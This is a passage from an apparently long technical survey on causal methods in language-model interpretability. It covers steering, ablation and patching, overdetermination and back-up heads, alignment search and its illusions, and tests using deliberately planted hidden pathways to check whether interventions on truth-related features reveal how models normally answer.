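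Nwadike and colleagues built steering directions from probes, from differences in means, and by optimising a vector to raise the probability of a correct final answer. They varied the component, position, strength, sign and frequency of the steering, and tested each setting on 256 or 512 problems. In the attention-head experiments they charted, no setting fixed more than 5 of 256 answers. Of the settings that fixed 5, one using the difference in means made 4 correct answers wrong, and one using an optimised vector spoiled 3. Steering all 22 available heads with probe directions fixed 3 answers and spoiled 7. Steering at several positions in each solution changed more outcomes, but mostly for the worse.

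Weak steering doesn't explain the null result, since steering changed the length of the solutions, how often the model backtracked and whether its final expression was readable. Using optimised vectors also partly addresses the concern that a good probe direction may be a poor steering direction, but the researchers optimised those vectors with the model's earlier steps held fixed. In the test, the model had to find the steps again.

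The experiment is strong evidence that no single direction makes this model reason correctly. The right move depends on the numbers in the problem, and a fixed vector can't specify that one problem needs 10 × 50 and another needs 8 × 25. But the correctness signal could still affect when the model abandons a line of search, so the experiment isn't strong evidence that the model doesn't use the signal. A direct test would push the signal towards "reachable" at a dead end and check whether the model stops going back.

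### Right answers that a model can represent but doesn't give

A fixed direction can't identify the correct answer, but researchers who already know it can look for it in the activations. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) did this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* for factual questions that language models got wrong. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions each. They called a failure readable if, somewhere in the middle layers, the first token of the correct answer scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type.

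Decoding the middle layers with the model's own output weights made the right answer readable in 23% to 42% of the failures. A trained probe gave 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. So in a sizeable minority of failures, the activations favoured the right answer over similar ones, but the model still started its reply with something else.

The model's final choice depends on the logit of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor. Ruscio and Thompson raised the final activation's component along the correct token's output direction to the level typical of successful answers. This made the correct token the model's top choice in 83% to 92% of all failures, while a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. Only 31% to 38% of the full answers were then correct, because the model often continued with the wrong words.

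This intervention can't correct unknown errors, because the experimenter has to supply the answer. It also works whether or not the model had the answer. Readable failures were slightly harder to repair than unreadable ones with a similar starting margin. Like Cho and colleagues' steering, the edit shows that a push in the right direction can change the output, but it doesn't show what normally determines the output.

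Removing a signal is a more informative test of whether the model uses it. In readable failures, Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction for the correct token at the layer where it was most readable. The final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, making the correct token 4 to 33 times less likely relative to its competitor. Removing a random direction of the same size changed the margin by less than 0.1 logits. They caution that they still need to recheck how they matched some questions to layers. If the result holds, the later layers were using the information about the correct answer, but other influences outweighed it.

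The wording of the question seems to be one of those influences. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases per model in which one way of presenting a question produced the right answer and another did not. When they copied activations from the successful version into the failing one about three-quarters of the way through the network, the correct first token scored highest in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying activations from a different question had this effect in at most 12%. The support for an answer can therefore vary with the prompt while the fact stays the same, and Nozick's adherence condition rules out this kind of instability.

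A direction for the token "Honolulu" represents a possible answer, not a judgement that the answer is true. The same middle layers might also support "Chicago". These experiments suggest that a model can use information about the right answer and still answer wrongly, but they don't show that anything in the model represented that answer as true.

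## Causes that interventions miss

When ablating part of a model changes an answer, that part mattered in some way. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the part had no role, because removing a cause doesn't always change the effect when an answer has more than one sufficient cause. This may be the normal situation for well-known facts.

### The theory behind ablation and patching

David Hume wrote in 1748 that with a cause and its effect, "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". The philosopher David Lewis developed this into a definition in 1973. An event E depends on an event C when both of these hold:

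1. if C had occurred, E would have occurred;
2. if C had not occurred, E would not have occurred.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research takes Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation for granted. In this theory, an event E depends on an event C if E would occur if C did, and would not occur if C did not. An ablation tests the second condition by making C not occur. Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but not required for it, and he later counted C as a cause whenever a chain of dependences links it to E.

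Patching turns the test into a number, the indirect effect. Let x be the original prompt, x′ an altered one, M(x) a component's activation on x, and Y(x, m) the output score on x when the experimenter sets that component to m. Then

indirect effect = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)).

For example, x might be the question "What is the capital of France?" and x′ "What is the capital of Italy?" The score could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If the score on x is normally 4, and falls to 1 when the experimenter replaces the component's activation with its activation on x′, the indirect effect is 3.

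### Two features that are each enough

An effect is overdetermined when it has several causes that are each sufficient. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken with either rock alone, so neither throw meets condition 2, even though the rocks clearly broke the bottle.

The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose that a truth-tracking feature T and a familiarity feature F both respond to a candidate answer, each with a value of 0 or 1, and that the answer's lead over its nearest rival is

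5 × min(1, T + F) − 2.

The model gives the answer if this score is positive. One active feature is enough, and a second adds nothing.

| Candidate answer | T | F | Score | T removed | F removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact, such as "Paris" | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Little-known fact | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Popular error | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 |

Removing either the truth feature or the familiarity feature alone doesn't change the answer "Paris", but removing both does. An experimenter who removed only the truth feature would therefore see the same null result for "Paris" as for a popular error, where the feature has no role. Removing it changes the answer only for the little-known fact, which shows that the model can use the feature. Researchers tend to test on undisputed textbook facts, where truth and familiarity agree.

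Patching in the opposite direction does reveal the cause. If the experimenter starts with neither feature active and switches on T, the score rises from −2 to 3, an effect of 5 instead of 0. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two effects differ by an interaction term:

Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x′, M(x′)).

In the example, this is 3 − 3 − 3 − 2 = −5, which exactly cancels the effect of 5. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases like this, in which any single patch is enough to change the output but no single ablation is.

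It is harder to decide whether a truth feature is a cause when it is too weak to produce the answer by itself. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one. Under a definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, Jane is not a cause of Bob's death if Julie could have given him nothing. But if Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Jane is a cause, because both women would have had to act differently for Bob to live. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's status shouldn't depend on Julie's options, and prefers to count any contribution as a cause. Experimenters face the same problem when they choose whether to set a familiarity feature to zero or to its average, because that choice could determine whether a weak truth feature counts as a cause of the answer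 "Paris".

In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, where two or more causes act at once and each is enough to produce the effect, in a large language model. Contributions in a network usually add up, so removing one normally has some effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, then found connections in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, that behave like an OR gate. Removing one connection into a gate barely changed the output, but removing two did. The small effect of removing one partly follows from their method, since they classified a connection as part of an OR gate when ordinary patching missed it and reverse patching found it. The connections into each gate came almost entirely from components with the same function. Their tasks involved names, years and grammar, so it is still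 unknown whether truth and familiarity ever feed the same gate.

### When another component takes over

In preemption, two causes are each sufficient for an effect, but only one operates. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it without hers. Mueller expects an ablation to reveal the operating cause but not the back-up. However, if the back-up compensates fully, ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged and reveals neither.

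In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues found back-up attention heads in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads copy that name to the output. When the researchers removed all three, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name.

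McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw similar compensation in factual recall, which is closer to the "Paris" case. They tested Google DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's score. The model was trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

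In self-repair, the rest of a network offsets some of the effect of removing a component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling, without any other component taking over the head's function. Removing a head usually shortens the activation vector, and the model's final normalization divides by roughly that length, so the remaining contributions to the logits grow.

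Newer measurements differ on how much of the rest comes from back-ups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the three name-copying heads. The lead fell from 2.57 to 2.29, and the direct contribution of eight known back-up heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

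Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then weakened the difference between these neurons' activations on true and false statements in steps, from λ = 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference) to −1 (reversed). At each step they measured how much 81 later units contributed to the right verdict, and fitted

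contribution = own + γλ.

The slope γ reliably differed from zero for 68 units and was negative for 52 of them. Many units with a negative slope work against the verdict in the normal model, and do so less as the signal weakens. These units would then appear to take over as back-ups when they were only working against the verdict less.

The gradual response is good evidence for brakes in this task, but it doesn't exclude back-ups. The lines show averages over about 500 pairs of statements per model, and if a back-up switched on at a different point for each pair, the average could still be nearly straight. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the main neurons may represent the verdict the model is about to give rather than truth. The two accounts also seem to overlap, because in Gong and colleagues' figures the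 eight back-up heads were already contributing 0.57 before the removal.

If ablating a truth feature also stops another component from suppressing the answer, the feature was producing the answer and the ablation understates its contribution. If the ablation instead causes a back-up component to produce the answer, the model could have answered without the feature, and the back-up mechanism might be plain recall.

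Halpern's theory suggests a way to tell whether the removed component was the operating cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that the theory allows the experimenter to hold part of the actual situation fixed. Billy's rock missed, so we hold the miss fixed, remove Suzy's throw and find that the bottle doesn't break. Gong and colleagues did much the same. After removing the main heads, they held the eight back-up heads at their original outputs, and a further 0.57 of the lead disappeared. This method doesn't help with simultaneous causes. If both rocks hit at once, holding Billy's hit fixed leaves the bottle broken whatever Suzy does.

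### Chains that do not carry through

Attribution graphs show each step separately, but they may not get around these problems, because counterfactual dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. A truth feature can raise an intermediate feature, and the intermediate feature can raise "Paris", without "Paris" depending on the truth feature. Mueller repeats an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

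As an invented parallel, suppose a user wrongly suggests that Lyon is the capital of France. The suggestion lowers the score of "Paris" by 3, but it also activates a "user is mistaken" feature that raises that score by 3. Both edges in the graph would be real, because the suggestion activates the feature and ablating the feature would make the answer worse. Yet removing the suggestion would leave the score of "Paris" unchanged. Because Ameisen and colleagues' influence score takes absolute values, it would count the two routes as reinforcing each other.

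Halpern gives conditions which guarantee that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. One sufficient pair of conditions is that B lies on every path from A to C and that A can bring about every value B can take. Mueller thinks these conditions will rarely hold for neurons, heads or features, since a network has many parallel paths. The whole residual stream at one layer would lie on every path, but it is too coarse to interpret.

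To confirm a causal chain from a truth feature to a model's answer, an experimenter has to change the feature and measure the answer itself. This test can reject false chains, but it may also reject real causes when the model has redundant features that can produce the same answer after the first is changed.

Keeping only features that affect the answer also removes features that explain how an intermediate feature arises. Mueller showed this with Pythia 70M, a model that continues a numbered list with the next number. Samuel Marks and colleagues had traced this behaviour to one mechanism that copies patterns from earlier in the text and another that gives the next item in a sequence. The feature for the next item appeared in layer 3 of their graph with no incoming edges, so the graph didn't show how the model computed it.

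Mueller used the same method but targeted that feature's activation instead of the next token. The new graph contained features for particular numbers in the earliest layer, then features for lists of numbers in any order, then features for increasing sequences. Another path led from features for commas in general to features for commas in lists of numbers. The target feature responded mainly to numbers rather than to all kinds of sequences. But the graph also included features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the test prompts more than the general mechanism. These findings come from a single case, and Mueller labelled the features by hand.

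Tracing a truth feature in this way could show whether the network builds it from familiarity features, even when ablating the truth feature doesn't visibly change the answer. Palit and colleagues' graphs are a step in this direction. They end at a truth probe's score rather than at the answer, so they can't show whether the model uses the feature to answer.

### Remedies and their costs

Yetman regards overdetermination as a practical difficulty for every science that tests causes by intervening, not as an obstacle in principle. The obvious remedy is to remove components in combination, but n components have 2ⁿ subsets. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. In Haiku's largest transcoder, 235 features are active on an average token, and testing just the pairs would take 27,495 runs.

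An exhaustive test can also show that more than one group of neurons has the same effect. Yavuz asked three small models two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Patching 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the hero usually changed the answer from the villain to the hero, or made the equivalent change for other subjects. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two subsets of the 12 with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Since patching either subset is enough to displace the original answer, that answer is not overdetermined. But a researcher who found only one subset might mistake it for the whole mechanism.

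Gong and colleagues' method needs much less computation, because the number of runs is proportional to the number of components. It removes a known set of components and then measures how much the effect of ablating each remaining component grows. In GPT-2 small, it identified the known back-up heads with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely inactive back-up can look identical to an irrelevant component until someone removes the main one. The method works only if the researcher already knows what to remove first. On other tasks, its ranking agreed only weakly with a direct measure of repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

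To apply this to truth, a researcher would ablate the familiarity feature and test whether removing the truth feature then has a larger effect. In the worked example, the effect of removing T rises from 0 to 5. The interaction between the two features, which is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects, is also 5. However, ablating familiarity must leave the truth feature intact, and the two are hard to separate because they agree on nearly every well-known fact.

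Interactions can be large enough to reverse a component's apparent role. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that lowered the correct name's lead by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 after they ablated the main heads. Ablating all 144 heads did less damage than ablating the 26 in the known circuit. Grouping components reduces the number of tests. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) used 240 combinations of ablated heads to study interactions between main, back-up and opposing heads in the same circuit. This was feasible because earlier work had identified those groups, but nobody has identified equivalent groups for truth and familiarity.

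Chen and colleagues recommend combining ordinary and reverse patching, which takes little extra compute. Reverse patching finds components that can each produce the answer on their own, but misses those that work only together. Like steering, it also shows only that a feature can affect the answer, not that it normally does.

Sometimes a model stores a single feature redundantly. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that in a language model with an unusual feed-forward layer, ablating a single readable unit changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, because training had spread each feature over many units. Removing the feature's direction removes it from all of them at once. Removing a truth direction would therefore address several copies of the same signal, but not a separate feature that tracks how familiar a statement is.

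Choosing different data may be the most practical remedy. In the table, a single ablation is enough to show the truth feature's role when the fact is little known. When an intervention replaces activations, the source of the replacements also matters. Yavuz gave a small model ten questions about capitals and set 12 neurons to zero, which cut the right option's lead by 27%. Replacing those neurons' activations with ones from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried anything specific to a question. But a feature that marked each answer as true would also have the same value across a set of true answers, so testing for it requires replacement activations from false statements.

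Little-known facts also have drawbacks. The model may not know them, and results from them may not apply to well-known answers like "Paris". A model could rely on a truth feature for obscure facts while recall preempts that feature for famous ones.

### What a null ablation establishes

If a model still answers "Paris" after a truth feature is removed, it did not need that feature to give the answer while the rest of the model was working. Familiarity may be the only cause, truth and familiarity may each be sufficient, or truth may normally cause the answer, with recall as a backup. The result also doesn't weaken any evidence that the feature carries information about truth or tracks it, because that evidence comes from different tests.

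Later activations can narrow down the explanations for a null result. If they change in ways that offset the feature's removal, the network has compensated, and the feature was probably contributing. If they don't change, compensation can't be the explanation, but overdetermination still can. In the worked example, min(1, T + F) stays at 1 when one feature is removed, so later components receive the same input.

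If removing a feature doesn't change a model's answers, that is evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. The evidence is strongest when the prompts are true but unfamiliar, the model answers them correctly, and a newly trained probe can't recover the removed information anywhere that could still affect the answer. The experimenter should also have removed any known back-ups for the feature. If the answers stay the same, the model can produce them without the feature or those back-ups. A different truth signal, along a direction that the probe did not find, could still be one of the causes.

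## Interventions that give the right answer by the wrong route

Ablation can miss a real cause, and other interventions can make a feature look like a cause when it isn't. Suppose an experimenter copies the activation along a "truth" direction from a run on a false statement into a run on a true one, and the model's verdict changes from "true" to "false". This shows that the later layers respond to the altered activation, but the model may use a different mechanism to reach its verdicts when nobody intervenes. This mistake is most likely when researchers choose a direction because it changes the output.

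### Searching for a direction by its effect

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm, including its intermediate variables, then searches the activations for the part that plays the role of each variable.

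In one of the original test cases, a network receives two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and compares the results. Suppose only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". If the experimenter overwrites the algorithm's variable for the first pair with its value from another input, whose first pair doesn't match, then neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "yes". A network that uses this algorithm should also switch to "yes" when the experimenter copies in the corresponding part of its activations from the other input.

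That part need not consist of whole neurons, so the method learns new coordinates. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the copying step, called an interchange, as

ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D) W h_target + D W h_source].

Here W is an invertible matrix, usually a rotation, that converts activations to the new coordinates. D is a matrix that selects the coordinates standing for the variable. The formula takes those coordinates from the source run and the rest from the target run, then converts the result back. If W is a rotation and the variable has one coordinate, with direction v of length 1, this becomes

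ĥ = h_target + [v·(h_source − h_target)] v.

The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts W to minimise

−(1/N) Σ log p(c | x, ĥ),

where x is the target input, c is the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap, and the sum runs over N swaps. In the example, c is "yes". The method's score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps after which the network's answer matches c. As Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a perfect score for every variable means that all the interventions have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

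The original experiments found perfect matches for the equality variable and for a variable that recorded whether one word's meaning entails another's. The entailment variable, but not the equality variable, turned out to break down into information about the identity of the words. A direction that scores perfectly as a match for "this statement is true" might similarly consist of information about which city and country the statement names.

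### A dormant route in a small network

Patching a direction changes an answer in the expected way only if the direction's activity differs between the source and the target and later layers respond to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, pointed out that a search can meet both requirements by combining two unrelated directions. One carries the information but doesn't affect later layers, while the other could affect the output but never varies on ordinary inputs. Patching the direction halfway between them changes the answer.

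Their example is a network that takes a number x and outputs the same number. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3.

Without intervention, only unit 3 determines the output. Unit 1 contains x but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5, so that the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the target, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if unit 3 had been copied from the source, although unit 3 still has the value 1.

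Removing the direction does not guard against this mistake. It turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0 for every input. An experimenter who patched and removed this direction would wrongly conclude that, in normal operation, the network needs the direction and the direction is enough to set the output.

Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in real language models. In GPT-2 small, alignment search found a direction inside a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the order of two names, although earlier work had concluded that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also patched facts, for example by copying a direction from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" to make the model answer "Paris". They showed that such a patch is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the layer's weights, which could explain why other researchers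 had changed a model's facts by editing layers that apparently did not store them. They did not reject the method altogether, and they also found a direction for name order in the residual stream that further experiments on the mechanism confirmed.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling these directions illusions. Activations naturally vary along directions that have no effect on later layers, so a genuine representation will usually include some of that variation. They also criticised Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions, which splits a direction into the part that the next weights map to zero and the remainder, then patches along the remainder alone. If the effect shrinks greatly, the direction counts as illusory. But by this test, unit 3 in the three-unit network is also illusory, although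 everyone agrees it is genuine. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5.

That result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code restored its length, and argue that this makes the problem worse. But by direct calculation, patching along the remainder at full length produces 5, so unit 3 passes. The suspect direction also passes, because every remainder in this network lies along the same line. In this example, the test rejects both directions if the remainder is left short and accepts both if its length is restored.

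Wu and colleagues' stronger point is that the directions in GPT-2's feed-forward layers had an interchange accuracy of at most 4.2%, although the model gets 91.6% of the examples right. They obtained about 85% in their own work on another model, and regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far a patch narrowed the gap between the two names' logits, a gap that can change a lot without changing the answer.

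The two sides are partly answering different questions. The direction (1, 1, 0) reflects something the small network can really do, as Wu and colleagues maintain. But it doesn't help explain why the network output 1 when it received 1, because unit 2 was zero. To establish that a feature that tracks the truth caused a model's answer, researchers need to explain why the model gave that answer to that input.

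### States that ordinary inputs don't produce

A dormant route works only if the intervention produces an off-distribution state. Grant and colleagues show that copying a single coordinate from one natural activation to another can easily produce such a state. Suppose that the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), a combination that does not occur naturally even though each coordinate does. This point is √2 × r from the centre, about 41% farther from the centre than the edge is. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex regions that avoid this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

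They then tested three common methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding a difference in means, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and alignment search. For alignment search they used the version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which also learns how many coordinates a variable needs. Their main measure was earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to match another set. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

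An intervention can move an activation h far from its usual values without doing harm. If the change v lies in a direction that the next weight matrix M ignores, then M(h + v) = Mh, and the rest of the network receives the same input as before. The harmful cases involve a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues built an example in which a layer of three units feeds a score, and a positive score means class A. If we read A as "true" and B as "false", adding the difference in class means to activations from B is the steering experiment that Marks and Tegmark ran on false statements.

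| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes both B examples to A. In the first, the whole score comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates. In the second, the change comes through unit 1, which also responds to a natural A example. Someone who looked only at the scores would count both as successes for the same explanation.

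A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of this example, the steered network gives the expected answer in most contexts, but in some it gives a third class that neither the context nor the original activation would have produced. Grant and colleagues conclude that experimenters should test an intervention in many contexts, although no one can test them all.

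An unnatural route may be acceptable if a developer only wants to control the output, but it is a serious problem for a claim about what the model normally does. Grant and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to alignment search to keep each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the intended values. In the language model, a small penalty reduced divergence from natural activations without lowering interchange accuracy. But the penalty reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell the two apart.

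### Planting pathways to test the tests

Right-route and wrong-route interventions are hard to tell apart because nobody knows which successful interventions on a real model used the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding their own hidden pathways to real models. They used GPT-2 small, two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters), and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the other, it chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet".

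Each planted unit reads the input to a later layer along a direction u and computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any prompt in the experiment. The unit is therefore silent unless an intervention pushes the activations past anything those prompts produce, and the models' ordinary answers don't change. After each intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the planted units off. If an intervention had produced the intended answer and the answer now flipped back, it had succeeded by the wrong route. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

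Liu and Chen first tested whether wrong-route successes lie unusually far from natural activations. They used two standard measures, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest. Both did worse than chance on the pronoun task, with AUROCs from 0.21 to 0.46 across the models, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. On pronouns, the wrong-route successes were usually closer to natural activations than the right-route ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted shortcut lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. An intervention can therefore stay close to natural activations where it is applied and still use the wrong route.

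Their own test looks at what happens afterwards. For each later feed-forward neuron, they record the range of activity in normal runs that end in the same answer. They then repeat the intervention with every neuron held within its range. If m is the answer's lead in logits after the intervention and m′ is its lead with the limits in place, the hidden-pathway contribution is

max(0, m − m′) / (typical lead in normal runs).

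In a made-up example, the limits cut the lead from 3 to 0.6, and the typical lead is 2. The contribution is (3 − 0.6)/2 = 1.2, so the decision depended heavily on activity that doesn't occur in normal runs with that answer.

The test separated wrong-route successes from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. These high scores are partly by design, since the test detects units outside that range, and Liu and Chen describe these cases as a sanity check. In a harder version, the pathway acted through 128 existing neurons and kept each within its normal range, so that only their combination was unnatural. The AUROC then fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards similar natural ones before applying the limits raised the AUROC to 0.73–0.85 in the Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task.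 This change didn't reliably help with pronouns in Qwen (0.48) or GPT-2 (0.57).

### What alignment search finds when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen also tested a direction optimised for its effect. They trained alignment search on the models with planted pathways, with a single direction as the variable. For pathways visible in individual units, the table gives the share of the search's successes in which the planted pathway supplied more than half of the answer's lead.

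| Model | Pronouns | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On pronouns, between 81% and 100% of the successes ran mainly through a route that the model never used on its normal prompts. The training objective allows this because it rewards the right output by any route. The figures for verbs in the smaller models are probably lower because the natural signal is stronger there, which makes a shortcut less useful. The search also used the harder-to-detect pathways much less often, in at most 25% of its successes on pronouns.

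The strength of an intervention also matters. Liu and Chen took directions that alignment search had learned from the unaltered models, so the planted pathways could not have influenced which directions it chose, and applied them at up to four times the strength of a normal swap. In the Pythia models, 39% to 63% of the successes on pronouns still ran mainly through visible planted pathways. This makes it harder to interpret experiments that steer at several times normal activation, including those researchers use to check attribution graphs.

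In another experiment, Liu and Chen barred the search from the main directions of variation and from the direction it had learned on the unaltered model. In GPT-2, it still changed the pronoun in 12% to 26% of cases with visible pathways, but every success was false because it ran through the planted units. A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers helped the unrestricted search. In one set of GPT-2 runs, it cut the planted pathways' share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix the restricted search, where nearly all the remaining successes were still false, so it works only if the search can reach a genuine signal.

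Liu and Chen deliberately built effective hidden pathways, so these percentages don't show how often such pathways occur naturally. To find out, they tested unmodified models and counted a success as suspect if its hidden-pathway contribution exceeded 1. Among ordinary patches, difference-in-means patches and alignment searches, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task were suspect. In Pythia-6.9B, they also ran restricted searches that excluded the largest direction of variation and the direction found by the ordinary search. None of the 2,232 successes from these restricted searches was suspect. A restricted search can evidently succeed because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

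Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. In restricted searches on verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes were suspect in one setting and 47 of 155 in another, just over 30% in each. On pronouns, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All the suspect successes came from interventions at the final token that drove normally active neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there was no planted unit to switch off, and because limiting some neurons may make others compensate.

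The result for GPT-2 and Pythia suggests that standard patches on these simple tasks do not depend on highly abnormal neurons, but the test could have missed a subtler hidden pathway. When Liu and Chen applied the same cut-off to the altered models, it detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-route successes that were visible in individual units, but at most 2.6% of those that depended on combinations of units. The test also does not cover routes through attention or through activity at other positions.

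### A control one token away

Researchers can also check an intervention by repeating it at a position that should not matter. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), which studies how models rate the likelihood that their answers are right. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its earlier answer, then asked for a confidence rating. Their interventions suggested that the model stores an assessment of the answer at the line break immediately after it, and later uses that assessment to produce the rating. They used the token after the line break as a control.

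One experiment replaced the answer's embeddings with averages, which destroyed the model's confidence in answers it had rated highly, and then restored the original activation at a single position and layer. At layer 25, restoring the activation at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token, the control, recovered −1.4%. The disturbance was about the same size at both positions, where the altered activations had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the originals. If any disturbance of that size were enough to change the rating, the control should have changed it too.

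The control is informative because probes could also read information about confidence and correctness at the next token. The experiment therefore distinguishes a position where the information is usable from one where it is only present. In swaps between different questions, replacing the line break's activation in a high-confidence run with one from a low-confidence run lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence changed the rating less, so the mismatch between questions can't account for the whole effect.

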